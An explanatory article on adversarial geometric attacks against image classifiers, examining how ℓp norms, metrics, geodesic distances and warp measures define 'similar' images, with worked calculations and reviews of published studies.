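# Measuring image similarity for geometric attacks, and why bounded rotations and translations are used instead

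## Geometric attacks and the three meanings of "similar"

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, stored as a grid of numbers, and returns a label such as "dog" or "seven". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures. A network can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on an adversarial example, which is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make the network fail. A geometric attack produces an adversarial example by turning, shifting, rescaling or warping the content of a picture, while a person still sees the same object. Most research has instead studied attacks that leave the content in place and add a small number to each pixel.

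The problem is older than modern image recognition. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes 2004 work on emails that got past spam filters among the early cases. It credits the term "adversarial example" to Szegedy and colleagues, who showed about a decade later that deep networks for images have the same weakness.

An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a car, and a classifier that answered "car" would be right. A claim that a classifier withstands attack therefore needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that nobody can properly test a defence without one, since there is no agreed result that would refute the defence. Capabilities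 matter most here. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) writes them as a function that maps an image to the set of images the attacker may submit in its place.

### A definition with one firm half

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, a study of rotations and shifts, define an adversarial example in two parts. Given a classifier C and an image x, the altered image x′ is an adversarial example if

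- C(x′) ≠ C(x), meaning that the label changes, and
- x′ is "visually similar" to x.

Anyone can check whether the label changed by running the classifier on x and x′. But the condition, as worded, also holds when the classifier gets x wrong and x′ right, which isn't really an attack. *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, an earlier workshop version of the work by Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues, excludes this case by using the true label y and requiring C(x) = y and C(x′) ≠ y.

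Visual similarity is the harder part to define. The paper acknowledges that it does not define it precisely, and that doing so would be "extraordinarily difficult" because it would require a formal account of human perception. The workshop version adds that as long as the right notion of similarity is unclear, it is essentially impossible to argue that a model is truly secure.

### The norm ball as a stand-in

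Researchers needed a condition that a computer could check, and they settled on the size of the pixel-by-pixel difference. Subtract x from x′ at each of the n pixel values, and combine the differences into one number, the ℓp norm:

$$\|x'-x\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x'_i-x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares. As p goes to infinity, the largest difference dominates, so the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one value. If three values change by 3, 0 and −4, the ℓ2 norm is 5 and the ℓ∞ norm is 4. The images within a chosen distance ε of x form the norm ball around x, and the attacker may use any of them.

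Jordan and colleagues give the usual ℓ∞ limits for two standard test sets. For CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, the limit is 8/255, so each colour value on the scale from 0 to 255 may change by at most 8. For MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, the limit is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Research on adversarial examples has used norms from the start. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the change with the smallest ℓ2 norm that would produce the wrong label, and by 2018 limiting the norm had become standard. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) inferred the same rules from well over fifty papers. The attacker receives an image at random from the data and may add any change with an ℓp norm up to ε. This limit is appealing because it makes robustness a definite quantity,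 namely the classifier's worst error within the ball of radius ε around each image, averaged over images. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model "highly limited" but defend it, arguing that a classifier that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

As Engstrom and colleagues state the convention, x′ is a valid adversarial example *if and only if* it lies in the ball. The reason they give for it covers one direction only: two images that are close enough in some ℓp norm do look similar. They say outright that the converse need not hold, because a small rotation usually looks similar to a person and can still produce a large norm. (The workshop version has "contrapositive" at this point, which must be a slip. The contrapositive of "close implies similar" is "dissimilar implies not close", and that is the same claim over again.)

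Even the direction that they do claim depends on the words "close enough". An MNIST limit of 0.3 lets a black background pixel turn dark grey, which anyone can see. The case is less clear at 8/255, and some recent authors have become careful about it. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes its 8/255 changes as small but "not strictly imperceptible". Those changes averaged 0.067 on LPIPS, a computed score of how different two pictures look, which is close to the 0.074 for a harmless two-pixel crop and resize. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, also avoids calling 8/255 imperceptible. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a change with a small norm can greatly alter what people perceive if it removes an important edge.

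Gilmer and colleagues observe that the images at exactly distance ε from a given picture include some that are obviously different from it and others that take a viewer a long time to tell apart from it. Enlarging the ball until it includes rotations does not fix the convention, because a larger ε adds more images of both kinds.

### Turning and shifting a picture by formula

A rotation followed by a shift needs only three numbers: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv, both in pixels. Engstrom and colleagues put the point (0, 0) at the centre of the image and send the pixel at (u, v) to a new position (u′, v′):

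$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u$$

$$v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

Take a pixel 10 places to the right of the centre and 4 above it, and let θ = 30°, δu = 3 and δv = −2. The cosine of 30° is 0.866 and the sine is 0.5. The rotation gives

- u: 10 × 0.866 − 4 × 0.5 = 6.66
- v: 10 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.866 = 8.46

and the shift then takes the pixel to (9.66, 6.46). The order matters. Shifting first and rotating afterwards would put the same pixel at (10.26, 8.23).

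Neither result is a place on the grid, because pixels sit at whole numbers. Software deals with this by working backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it computes which point of the old image should land there, and reads off a value at that point. The new pixel at (10, 7), for instance, comes from the old point (10.56, 4.29), which lies among the four old pixels at (10, 4), (11, 4), (10, 5) and (11, 5). Bilinear interpolation mixes the values of those four, giving more weight to the nearer ones. Write a = 0.56 for the horizontal fraction and b = 0.29 for the vertical one:

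$$\text{new value} = (1-a)(1-b)\,x_{10,4} + a(1-b)\,x_{11,4} + (1-a)\,b\,x_{10,5} + ab\,x_{11,5}$$

The weights are 0.31, 0.40, 0.13 and 0.16. Suppose a sharp vertical edge runs between the two columns, with black (0) on the left and white (255) on the right. The new pixel then gets a value of about 143, a middle grey that may not appear anywhere in the original. So unlike a shift by a whole number of pixels, a rotation softens edges as well as moving them.

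Rotation also leaves gaps at the corners of the frame. When a square picture turns by 30° inside a fixed square frame, its corners leave the frame, and about 15% of the frame has no part of the picture behind it. Engstrom and colleagues mostly fill the gaps with black. They also try a "black canvas", a black border wide enough that the transformation cuts off none of the original, and mirror padding, which continues the picture by reflecting it at its edge. Classifiers that they trained with one filling and tested with another lost a significant amount of accuracy. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) avoided the gaps in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, where they asked vision-language models whether one picture was a rotated copy of another. They turned their photographs only by 90°, 180° and 270°, because those angles leave no blank pixels.

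### Indistinguishable, alike, same label

A photograph of a dog rotated by 30°, the largest angle that Engstrom and colleagues allow, may or may not count as similar to the original, depending on what "similar" means.

A rotated picture of a dog is not similar to the original if "similar" means *indistinguishable*, so that a person comparing the two sees no difference. The dog leans, and the usual filling leaves black triangles in the corners. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) formalize this sense of the word. They suppose a "true perceptual distance" d\*, defined as how different two images appear to people, and a threshold ε\*, which may vary from one image to the next, such that people cannot tell x from x′ as long as d\*(x, x′) ≤ ε\*. This definition is exact but not usable in practice because, as they acknowledge, d\* is not easy to compute. Gilmer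 and colleagues add that whether people can tell two images apart depends on how long they have to decide and whether they have any motive to look for differences.

The leaning dog is more likely to qualify if "similar" means *alike*, so that the observer sees a difference but judges it to be small. Most people would probably accept the image as similar, though this is a matter of degree and there is no sharp cutoff at 30°. This sense seems closest to what Engstrom and colleagues have in mind, since they limit the angle to "maintain the visual similarity" of the images. But the wording in this literature is inconsistent. Their introduction describes adversarial examples as "almost indistinguishable" from natural images, and Jordan and colleagues speak of small rotations that people cannot perceive, yet allow angles of up to 7.5° in their experiments. Whether people notice a rotation of that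 size would have to be measured.

If "similar" means *same label*, so that people still give the object the same name, the leaning dog counts as similar. So does an upside-down dog, though few people would say the two pictures look alike. An upside-down handwritten 6 does not, because it becomes a 9. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing attacks with human raters, makes this a formal condition: the label that people most often give to x′ must be the one they most often give to x. It treats imperceptibility as a separate condition and measures it in an unusual way. Raters judge how modified a picture looks without seeing the original, and their average rating must stay within a set tolerance of the average for unaltered pictures. A tilted dog with neatly cropped edges might well meet this condition, since many real photographs are crooked, even though the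 tilt would be obvious beside the original.

Two images that people cannot tell apart will nearly always get the same label, but two that are only similar may not. For example, closing the small gap in a letter C makes it an O.

The difference between these senses is easy to miss because researchers have used all three to justify the same norm ball. Jordan and colleagues say that small pixel noise leaves an image "perceptually indistinguishable" from the original. Engstrom and colleagues say that the two are visually similar. Carlini and colleagues justify the ball by assuming that small changes do not alter the true class. All three claims can be true together when ε is tiny, but with a 30° rotation one has to choose which sense of "similar" to use.

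The relevant sense of "similar" depends on the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. One real attack they describe is largely geometric. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the video, or film a television screen, to evade software that detects copyrighted material. Viewers can see that the picture has been altered, but they don't mind as long as they can follow the fight.

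### A distance or a range

In mathematics, a metric is a distance that is never negative, is zero only when the two items are identical, and is the same in both directions. It must also satisfy the triangle inequality, under which the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The ℓp norms with p ≥ 1 satisfy all of these rules. People who work on images use "perceptual metric" more loosely, for any computed score meant to match how different two pictures look to people, whether or not it obeys the rules. Jordan and colleagues, for example, require only that a score be symmetric, reflexive (so that every image counts as similar to itself) and quick to compute.

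That leaves two ways to write a threat model for moved pixels. One keeps the ball but replaces the norm with a better distance D, allowing every image x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε. A single bound ε would then cover rotations, warps, added noise and mixtures of them. It is hard to find a D that is small between a dog and the same dog tilted, but large between that dog and a different animal.

The other way to define similarity is to limit the transformation itself, without measuring the distance between images. Engstrom and colleagues allow any rotation of up to 30° in either direction, together with shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size. They take this as 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that they use at 299 × 299 pixels. An angle and two shifts specify each permitted image, so an attacker can simply try combinations on a grid. This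 lowered a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93% to 3%. Choosing the limits of 30° and 10% still requires a judgement about similarity, and the only reason they give for those limits is that the images should stay visually similar.

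## What calculation shows about pixel norms and about any distance

Two artificial images show how poorly pixel norms measure similarity when an image is moved. Both are greyscale and 32 × 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

In the first picture, the left half is black and the right half is white. Shifting it one pixel to the right and filling the empty column with black moves the boundary by one column, so 32 pixels go from 1 to 0 and the other 992 stay the same. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is 1, the largest value possible, and the ℓ2 norm is √32, or about 5.7.

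The second picture consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black and white. Shifting it one pixel to the right, with the column that leaves on the right coming back in on the left, turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. All 1,024 pixels change by 1, so the ℓ2 norm of the change is √1024 = 32. This is the largest possible distance between two images of this size, yet a second shift in the same direction brings the distance from the original back to 0.

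| Change to the picture | Pixels changed | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel altered by 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 limit | 1,024 | 0.031 | 1.0 |
| Half-black picture shifted by one pixel | 32 | 1 | 5.7 |
| Black block of 4 × 8 pixels painted on its white half | 32 | 1 | 5.7 |
| Stripes replaced by a blank middle grey | 1,024 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Stripes shifted by one pixel | 1,024 | 1 | 32 |

In ℓ2, the stripes are twice as far from their shifted copy as from a blank grey card. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, say that an image distance should be large when people see a large difference and small when people consider the images similar. They call the one-pixel shift a "classic example" of pixel norms failing to stay small. They also computed the image closest overall in ℓ2 to a set of slightly shifted copies of one picture. It is the pixel-by-pixel average of the copies,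 which is a blur. The grey card is the extreme case, since it is the average of the stripes and their negative.

The painted block shows why another choice of p would not help. The shift and the block each change 32 pixels by 1, so they have the same ℓp norm for every p. An ℓp norm depends only on the sizes of the changes, not their locations. Scrambling the pixels of both images in the same way could make them unrecognizable without changing the distance between them.

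### How little movement fits in the ball

The half-black picture has an unusually sharp edge, but ordinary pictures have the same problem. Shifting a picture one pixel to the right gives each pixel the value its left-hand neighbour had. The shifted picture therefore stays within the limit of 8/255 only if no two horizontally adjacent pixels differ by more than 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Even the smoothest possible fade from black to white across 32 columns slightly exceeds this limit, because it needs steps of 1/31, or 8.2 levels.

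Smaller movements stay within a limit of 8/255 only if they are very small. With bilinear interpolation, a shift of a tenth of a pixel changes the pixels at a black-and-white edge by a tenth of the full range, so the half-black picture can shift by no more than about 0.03 of a pixel. If it rotates about its centre, the ends of the edge move furthest, and they reach the limit at about 0.12°. Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30°, about 260 times as much.

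Jordan and colleagues remark that a large enough ball would cover such movements. But for the half-black picture, the ℓ∞ ball that covers a one-pixel shift has ε = 1, so it contains every image of the same size.

*Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) plots the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms for one MNIST digit as it moves horizontally and vertically, and reports that small movements give large values. It also reports that the norms, particularly ℓ∞, need not be symmetric across shifts. However, if no part of the digit leaves the frame, equal shifts to the left and right must give the same norm, because the original and shifted digits overlap in the same way. Any asymmetry must come from cropping or from comparing shifts along different axes, such as sideways and downwards.

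The broadest measurement for photographs is in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* by Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022). They scaled, rotated and shifted all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with bilinear interpolation, computed the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances between each image and its transformed copy, and plotted how often each value occurred. No pair counted as valid under the ℓp threat models.

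If that is right, a proof that a classifier withstands every change in the norm ball would cover none of these transformed pictures. The result is roughly what the rule for neighbouring pixels predicts, since hardly any photograph is free of jumps of more than 8 levels. It depends on how far the pictures moved, which the accompanying text leaves out. Elsewhere the paper uses the same limits as Engstrom and colleagues, along with the usual ℓ∞ limit. The text also describes the pairs as very similar to a human and "certainly semantically equivalent". Semantic equivalence is hard to dispute for modest movements of a photograph, but the paper supports the claim about human perception only with example pictures.

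However, two images from different categories may be very close in a pixel norm, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* notes.

### A chain from 6 to 9

Perhaps some other distance would do better. An argument from small steps seems to show that no metric could. Suppose that nobody notices a turn of 1°, and that a distance D is therefore zero for every such turn. Start with a handwritten 6 and make 180 more pictures, each turned by 1° more than the one before. The last picture is a 9. Writing x₀, x₁, …, x₁₈₀ for the pictures, the triangle inequality gives

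$$D(x_0,x_{180})\le D(x_0,x_1)+D(x_1,x_2)+\dots+D(x_{179},x_{180})=0$$

so the 6 is at distance zero from the 9. Strictly speaking, a metric may not give zero to two different images in the first place. The chain shows that relaxing this rule would be no help.

The problem comes from treating "too small to notice" as zero. Suppose instead that each 1° turn has distance 1, and that two images count as similar when their distance is at most 30. Neighbours in the chain are then similar, but the 6 and the 9 can be 180 apart. The triangle inequality only requires the distance from 6 to 9 to be at most 180 times the largest single step. With a threshold, each image in a chain can be similar to the next without the first being similar to the last.

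Any rule about which images are similar can be expressed as a distance that satisfies the metric axioms, as long as the rule is mutual, so that y is similar to x whenever x is similar to y. Let the distance be 0 for identical images, 1 for different images that are similar, and 2 for all other pairs. The triangle inequality holds because no distance exceeds 2, and the distances from two images to a third, different image add up to at least 2. The images within distance 1 of x are then x itself and all the images similar to it.

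Psychologists have long known that the axioms of distance are easy to satisfy. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977), a critique of theories that represent similarity as distance, calls them "very weak" on their own, since setting the distance between every two different things to 1 satisfies them. Tversky adds that people's rankings of pairs by similarity cannot easily refute the triangle inequality, because it is a statement about sums of distances.

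Tversky doubted that the triangle inequality describes human judgement. His 1977 example, adapted from William James, is that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, yet Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He concedes that such cases do not necessarily refute the inequality. The example also switches from geography to politics, and someone who compared all three countries in the same respect would not get this result.

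None of this yields a usable distance. An attacker or a defender needs a score that a computer can calculate from the pixels, but the distance with values 0, 1 and 2 requires already knowing which images are similar.

### Turning the picture before comparing

An obvious candidate is to turn one image until it matches the other as well as possible and to measure whatever difference remains. Write T_θ x for the image x turned by θ, and A for the set of allowed angles. The best-alignment distance is

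$$D_A(x,y)=\min_{\theta\in A}\|T_\theta x-y\|_2$$

If A contains every angle, a dog and the same dog tilted are at distance zero, as one would want. A 6 and an upside-down 6 are also at distance zero, and so the distance treats a 6 and a 9 as the same picture. It does obey the triangle inequality, at least for ideal rotations that lose nothing to interpolation or cropping. Suppose that a turn by φ brings x closest to y, and a turn by ψ brings y closest to z. Turning x by φ + ψ then gives

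$$\|T_{\varphi+\psi}x-z\|\le\|T_\psi T_\varphi x-T_\psi y\|+\|T_\psi y-z\|=\|T_\varphi x-y\|+\|T_\psi y-z\|$$

The last step relies on the fact that turning two images together leaves the distance between them unchanged.

Limiting A to 30° in either direction keeps the 6 apart from the 9, but it breaks this proof, because φ and ψ may both be 30° and their sum of 60° is not allowed. The inequality itself also fails for three copies of a disc, turned by 0°, 30° and 60°. The disc has a radius of 16 pixels and is half black and half white, on a black background. The copies at 0° and 30° match exactly after an allowed turn, as do those at 30° and 60°, so both distances are zero. Between 0° and 60°, the best allowed turn still leaves the discs 30° out of line. They differ over two wedges that make up a sixth of the disc, or about 134 pixels, so the distance is √134, about 11.6, whereas the triangle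 inequality would require it to be zero.

A threat model doesn't need the triangle inequality, because it only has to specify which images lie within ε of the original. But if ε is zero, the images within this distance are exactly the rotations of up to 30°, so the "distance" only restates the parameter range. A positive ε adds some pixel noise to each rotation.

A small change restores the inequality. Allow every angle, but charge for turning:

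$$D_\lambda(x,y)=\min_{\theta}\big(\|T_\theta x-y\|_2+\lambda|\theta|\big)$$

The penalty for two turns together is now at least as large as the penalty for the single turn that replaces them, so the earlier proof holds. An image and its 30° tilt are at most 30λ apart, and the 6 and the 9 are no longer at distance zero. Geodesic, deformation and Wasserstein distances penalize movement in more elaborate ways. The penalty λ is the number of units of pixel difference that count as equal to one degree of rotation. The algebra doesn't determine λ, so someone would have to set it based on what people see.

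### Whether similarity runs both ways

The rule with values 0, 1 and 2 required only that similarity be mutual. Tversky objects to distances mainly because human judgements of similarity often aren't mutual. People say that an ellipse is like a circle, but seldom that a circle is like an ellipse. When he asked 69 students to choose between "North Korea is similar to Red China" and the reverse, 66 chose the first. Two further groups of 77 students rated the same 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the order within each pair reversed between the groups. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first.

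Tversky found the same pattern with shapes and letters as with countries. Similarity ratings of 16 pairs of geometric figures were higher when the simpler or less regular figure came first. In another experiment, 32 people saw two block letters in succession, each for about a thousandth of a second, and said whether they were the same. One letter was a standard they knew in advance. When one letter contained the other, as E contains F, people wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time if the larger letter was the standard and 12.4% if the smaller one was.

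To explain this, Tversky replaced distance with a comparison of features. If A and B are the sets of features of a and b, and f measures how much a set of features stands out, the similarity of a to b is

$$S(a,b)=w\,f(A\cap B)-\alpha\,f(A\setminus B)-\beta\,f(B\setminus A)$$

The first term measures the features a and b share, and the other two subtract the features only a has and the features only b has. Tversky proposed that people attend more to the item they are asked about, which makes α larger than β. The extra bar of the E therefore lowers the similarity by the smaller weight β when people compare F to E, and by the larger weight α when they compare E to F, so E seems less like F than F seems like E.

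Later work weakened the objection but did not remove it. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) tried to extend the result and at first could not reproduce it. In their first experiment, 84 students rated pairs of animals and countries on a 9-point scale, and the averages for countries were 5.48 in one direction and 5.39 in the other. A second experiment, with 30 pairs of words and 261 students, also showed no reliable asymmetry in the ratings. A difference appeared only when each person rated both directions, one right after the other, and it was small (4.22 against 3.97). All of these items were words, so the experiments do not challenge the results for figures and letters.

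Another reply is that the asymmetry comes from sentence structure. *Similar and similar concepts* argues that a noun's position in the sentence determines which item serves as the standard, even if the nouns are nonsense words. This would explain the asymmetry between North Korea and China more easily than the asymmetry between letters, which people judged by pressing a key.

One can also keep a symmetric similarity and correct it for each item. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, reports that Nosofsky had shown in 1991 that many asymmetries, though not all, reflect a bias attached to individual items. Johannesson's model multiplies a symmetric similarity by the ratio of the two items' prominence. Eight people rated nine colours in every ordered pair, and the model's average error was 0.033, against 0.216 for a symmetric model. Some of that gain was inevitable,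 because the model has an extra number to adjust for each colour. Tversky accepted that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others. His formula is symmetric when the question is how similar two things are *to each other*, since α and β are then equal.

The objection is less serious for a threat model than it was for theories of the mind, because the altered image is always compared to the original. A score that works in that one direction is enough to define the allowed set. The direction could still affect what the set should contain. Tversky cites an experiment in which Rosch asked people to place lines on a board according to how different they felt. People placed a slightly tilted line closer to a fixed vertical one than they placed a vertical line to a fixed tilted one. If people judge photographs the same way, tilting a level picture by 10° looks like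 a smaller change than straightening a crooked one by 10°, but a range of 30° in either direction treats the two alike.

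## Distances built for moved pixels

The range of angles and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues use is itself a ball of a simple metric, one that compares only the rotated and shifted copies of one picture. Other researchers have built distances that depend on what the picture contains, or that cover irregular warps as well as rotations.

### A distance between angles and shifts

Take a movement that turns a picture by θ degrees and then shifts it by δ, where |δ| is the length of the shift in pixels. Define the size of the movement as

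$$N(\theta,\delta)=\max\left(\frac{|\theta|}{30},\frac{|\delta|}{3}\right)$$

and the distance between two copies of a picture as the size of the movement that takes one to the other. If several movements do so, as with a picture that looks the same after a half-turn, the smallest one counts. A copy turned by 15° and shifted by 1 pixel is at distance 0.5 from the original.

This is a true metric as long as cropping and resampling lose nothing. The distance is zero only when the copies are identical. Undoing a movement takes an opposite turn and a shift of the same length, so the distance is the same in both directions. For the triangle inequality, carry out two movements one after the other. Their angles add. The second turn swings the first shift round without changing its length, so the combined shift is at most as long as the two shifts laid end to end. The size of the combined movement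 is therefore at most

$$\max\left(\frac{|\theta_1|+|\theta_2|}{30},\frac{|\delta_1|+|\delta_2|}{3}\right)\le N(\theta_1,\delta_1)+N(\theta_2,\delta_2)$$

The half-black discs at 0°, 30° and 60°, which violated the inequality for the best-alignment distance, satisfy it here because neighbouring discs are 1 apart and the outer two are 2 apart.

The copies within distance 1 of the original are those rotated by up to 30° and shifted by up to 3 pixels. Engstrom and colleagues limit the horizontal and vertical shifts separately, so their range also includes a shift of 3 pixels in both directions, which moves the image 4.2 pixels diagonally. To match their range exactly, one can compare the parameters of two copies directly and replace |δ| with the larger of the horizontal and vertical differences. This distance is also a metric.

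Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, reject distances of this kind. They object to the plain ℓ2 distance between two lists of parameters, first because it mixes quantities of different natures. A turn of 30° with a shift of 3 pixels has size √(30² + 3²), or 30.1, almost all of it from the turn. In radians the same turn is 0.52, so the size becomes 3.04, almost all of it from the shift. Dividing each parameter by its limit removes the units, but the limits then make ten degrees count as much as one pixel. Choosing this ratio is the same choice as setting the penalty λ in the best-alignment distance.

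The choice of centre also matters. Turning a 28 × 28 picture by 30° about its corner pixel has the same effect as turning it by 30° about its centre and then shifting it by 9.9 pixels. The turn about the corner therefore has size 3.3, while the turn about the centre has size 1.

Their second complaint is that a good measure should depend on the image as well as the transformation. A 5° tilt is probably more obvious in a seascape with a level horizon than in a picture of a pebble, yet the parameter metric gives both the same distance. This is a fault if the limit on the angle is meant to reflect what viewers notice, since that varies with the picture. It isn't a fault if the threat is a badly mounted camera, because how far the camera can tilt doesn't depend on what it photographs.

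### The length of the path between two copies

An image with n pixel values is a point in a space of n dimensions. As a picture gradually turns or shifts, its point traces a path through that space, and all the copies that a family of transformations can produce form a curved surface. The geodesic distance between two copies is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on this surface. Fawzi and Frossard used it in 2015 in Manitest, a method for measuring how far one must transform an image before a classifier changes its answer. Kanbak and colleagues adopted the same distance and divided it by the norm of the image, so as to compare different images:

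$$\tilde d(x,x')=\frac{1}{\|x\|_2}\,\min_{\gamma}\,\text{length}(\gamma)$$

Here γ runs over the paths on the surface from x to x′, and length is ℓ2 length.

A white bar 1 pixel wide and 32 tall, on a black background, shows how path length differs from an ordinary pixel norm. Shifting the bar sideways by 1 pixel turns 32 pixels black and 32 white, so the ℓ2 norm of the change is √64 = 8. Shifting it by 10 pixels also gives 8, because the old and new bars don't overlap in either case. Along the path, each pixel of movement adds 8, so the path lengths are 8 and 80. Dividing these by the norm of the image, √32 ≈ 5.7, gives normalized distances of 1.4 and 14.

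ManiFool, the search method of Kanbak and colleagues, looks for a short path from an image to a copy that the classifier misclassifies.

1. Compute the gradient of the classifier's score, which gives the small pixel change that lowers the score fastest.
2. Replace this change, which is usually not a movement of the picture, with the small transformation that comes closest to it.
3. Choose a step length that lowers the score as much as possible, add a fraction of the previous step, and apply the resulting transformation.
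4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise repeat from the new image.

When there are more than two labels, ManiFool runs the search once for each of the most likely wrong labels and keeps the result with the smallest distance. Finding the shortest path exactly takes a lot of computation, so Kanbak and colleagues assume the direct path is the shortest. They cut it into small steps and add up the ℓ2 distances between successive images.

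Manitest searches differently. It works outwards from the original over a grid of parameter values until the label changes, which guarantees the nearest wrong answer on that grid. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Kanbak and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 MNIST digits and a small network:

| Allowed transformations | ManiFool distance | Manitest distance | ManiFool time | Manitest time |
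|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Shifts and rotations | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
| Shifts and scaling | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.2 s | 34.6 s |
| Shifts, rotations and scaling | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

The times are averages per image. A smaller distance means a better search, since the aim is to find the least movement that fools the network. The distances ManiFool finds are 1% to 9% too large, so a network looks slightly more robust than it is.

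Engstrom and colleagues object that a geodesic distance is harder to interpret than a range of angles and shifts. The bar illustrates their point. A distance of 1.33, the Manitest average for shifts and rotations, corresponds to moving the white bar sideways by 0.9 of a pixel. If we reverse black and white and fill the gaps with white, a given movement changes the pixels by the same amount as before, but the picture is much brighter and its norm is 31.5. The same distance now corresponds to moving the bar by 5.2 pixels, although people are unlikely to find the movement of a black bar five times harder to see.

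The distance is easier to defend for comparing networks on the same pictures, where its absolute size matters less. Using 5,000 ImageNet photographs, Kanbak and colleagues found that larger transformations were needed to fool deeper networks within the same family. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network for one more pass on pictures that ManiFool had transformed, which raised the average fooling distance from 1.13 to 1.78. The distance was 1.55 after training on pictures with random transformations of typical ManiFool size, and 1.10 after training on unaltered pictures. *Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness* (Paschali, Simson and colleagues, 2019) uses the distance to score the robustness of networks that classify skin lesions and mammograms.

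None of this tests what people see. One of Kanbak and colleagues' transformations made the network classify a horse as a basset hound. They describe the transformation as imperceptible, but their only evidence is the pair of pictures.

### The size of a warp

Rotations and shifts move every pixel by the same formula. A more flexible attack gives each pixel of the new image its own offset (Δu, Δv) to the point in the original where it gets its value. If that point falls between pixels, bilinear interpolation supplies the value. In a pure shift all the offsets are equal, and in a rotation they grow with distance from the centre. A 28 × 28 image has 784 offsets, so an attacker chooses 1,568 numbers instead of the three needed for a rotation and shift (one angle and two distances).

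One way to measure such a warp is by its longest arrow:

$$\max_i\sqrt{(\Delta u_i)^2+(\Delta v_i)^2}$$

Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) use this measure in *ADef*. Their attack builds a warp from many small deformations, each from a gradient step, and they demonstrate it on MNIST and on two ImageNet networks. The measure is easy to interpret, since a value of 2 means that no pixel gets its value from more than 2 pixels away.

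A limit on the longest arrow alone, though, can allow almost any change to an image. In the picture of one-pixel black and white stripes, every pixel has a neighbour of the opposite colour. If each pixel can take either its own value or that neighbour's, the stripes can become any black-and-white picture of the same size, including a 6 or a 9, with no arrow longer than 1. Photographs have less extreme texture, but they have the same problem wherever adjacent pixels can move independently.

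Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, measure how much neighbouring arrows differ. Their attack, stAdv, uses the total variation of the arrows:

$$L_{\text{flow}}=\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in\mathcal N(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}$$

The inner sum covers the neighbours q of pixel p. Turning stripes into an unrelated picture now scores high, because adjacent pixels must move differently, while a smooth bend scores low. A shift of any length scores zero because every pixel moves the same distance in the same direction, so a limit on total variation alone would let an attacker push a digit out of the frame.

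Xiao and colleagues don't set such a limit. They minimize the sum of a term that favors the wrong label and 0.05 times the total variation. This produces smooth warps but doesn't define a set of permitted images. It also complicates their comparison with pixel attacks. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand pixel changes, stAdv succeeded 49% of the time, while two pixel attacks succeeded 23% and 21% of the time. But the pixel attacks were limited to changes of 8 brightness levels, while stAdv had no fixed limit, and the network had never trained on warped images.

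Their warps seem to be small. When they searched for the least deformation that would fool the network on CIFAR-10, the root-mean-square length of the arrows was 0.0028. The paper doesn't give the unit. If it is pixels, the warp would typically change a colour value by less than one level in 255, which seems too little to fool a network. If it is the width of the image, the typical movement was 0.09 of a pixel, which is more plausible.

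They also ran an experiment with people, using 600 photographs from an ImageNet-like set. Participants saw an original and its warped version side by side for 2 seconds, then chose the one that looked more realistic. Across 2,740 answers, the 93 participants chose the warped version 47.01% of the time, with a margin of 1.96 percentage points. A rate of 50% would mean that the two looked equally realistic. The paper concludes that the warped pictures are "almost indistinguishable from natural images".

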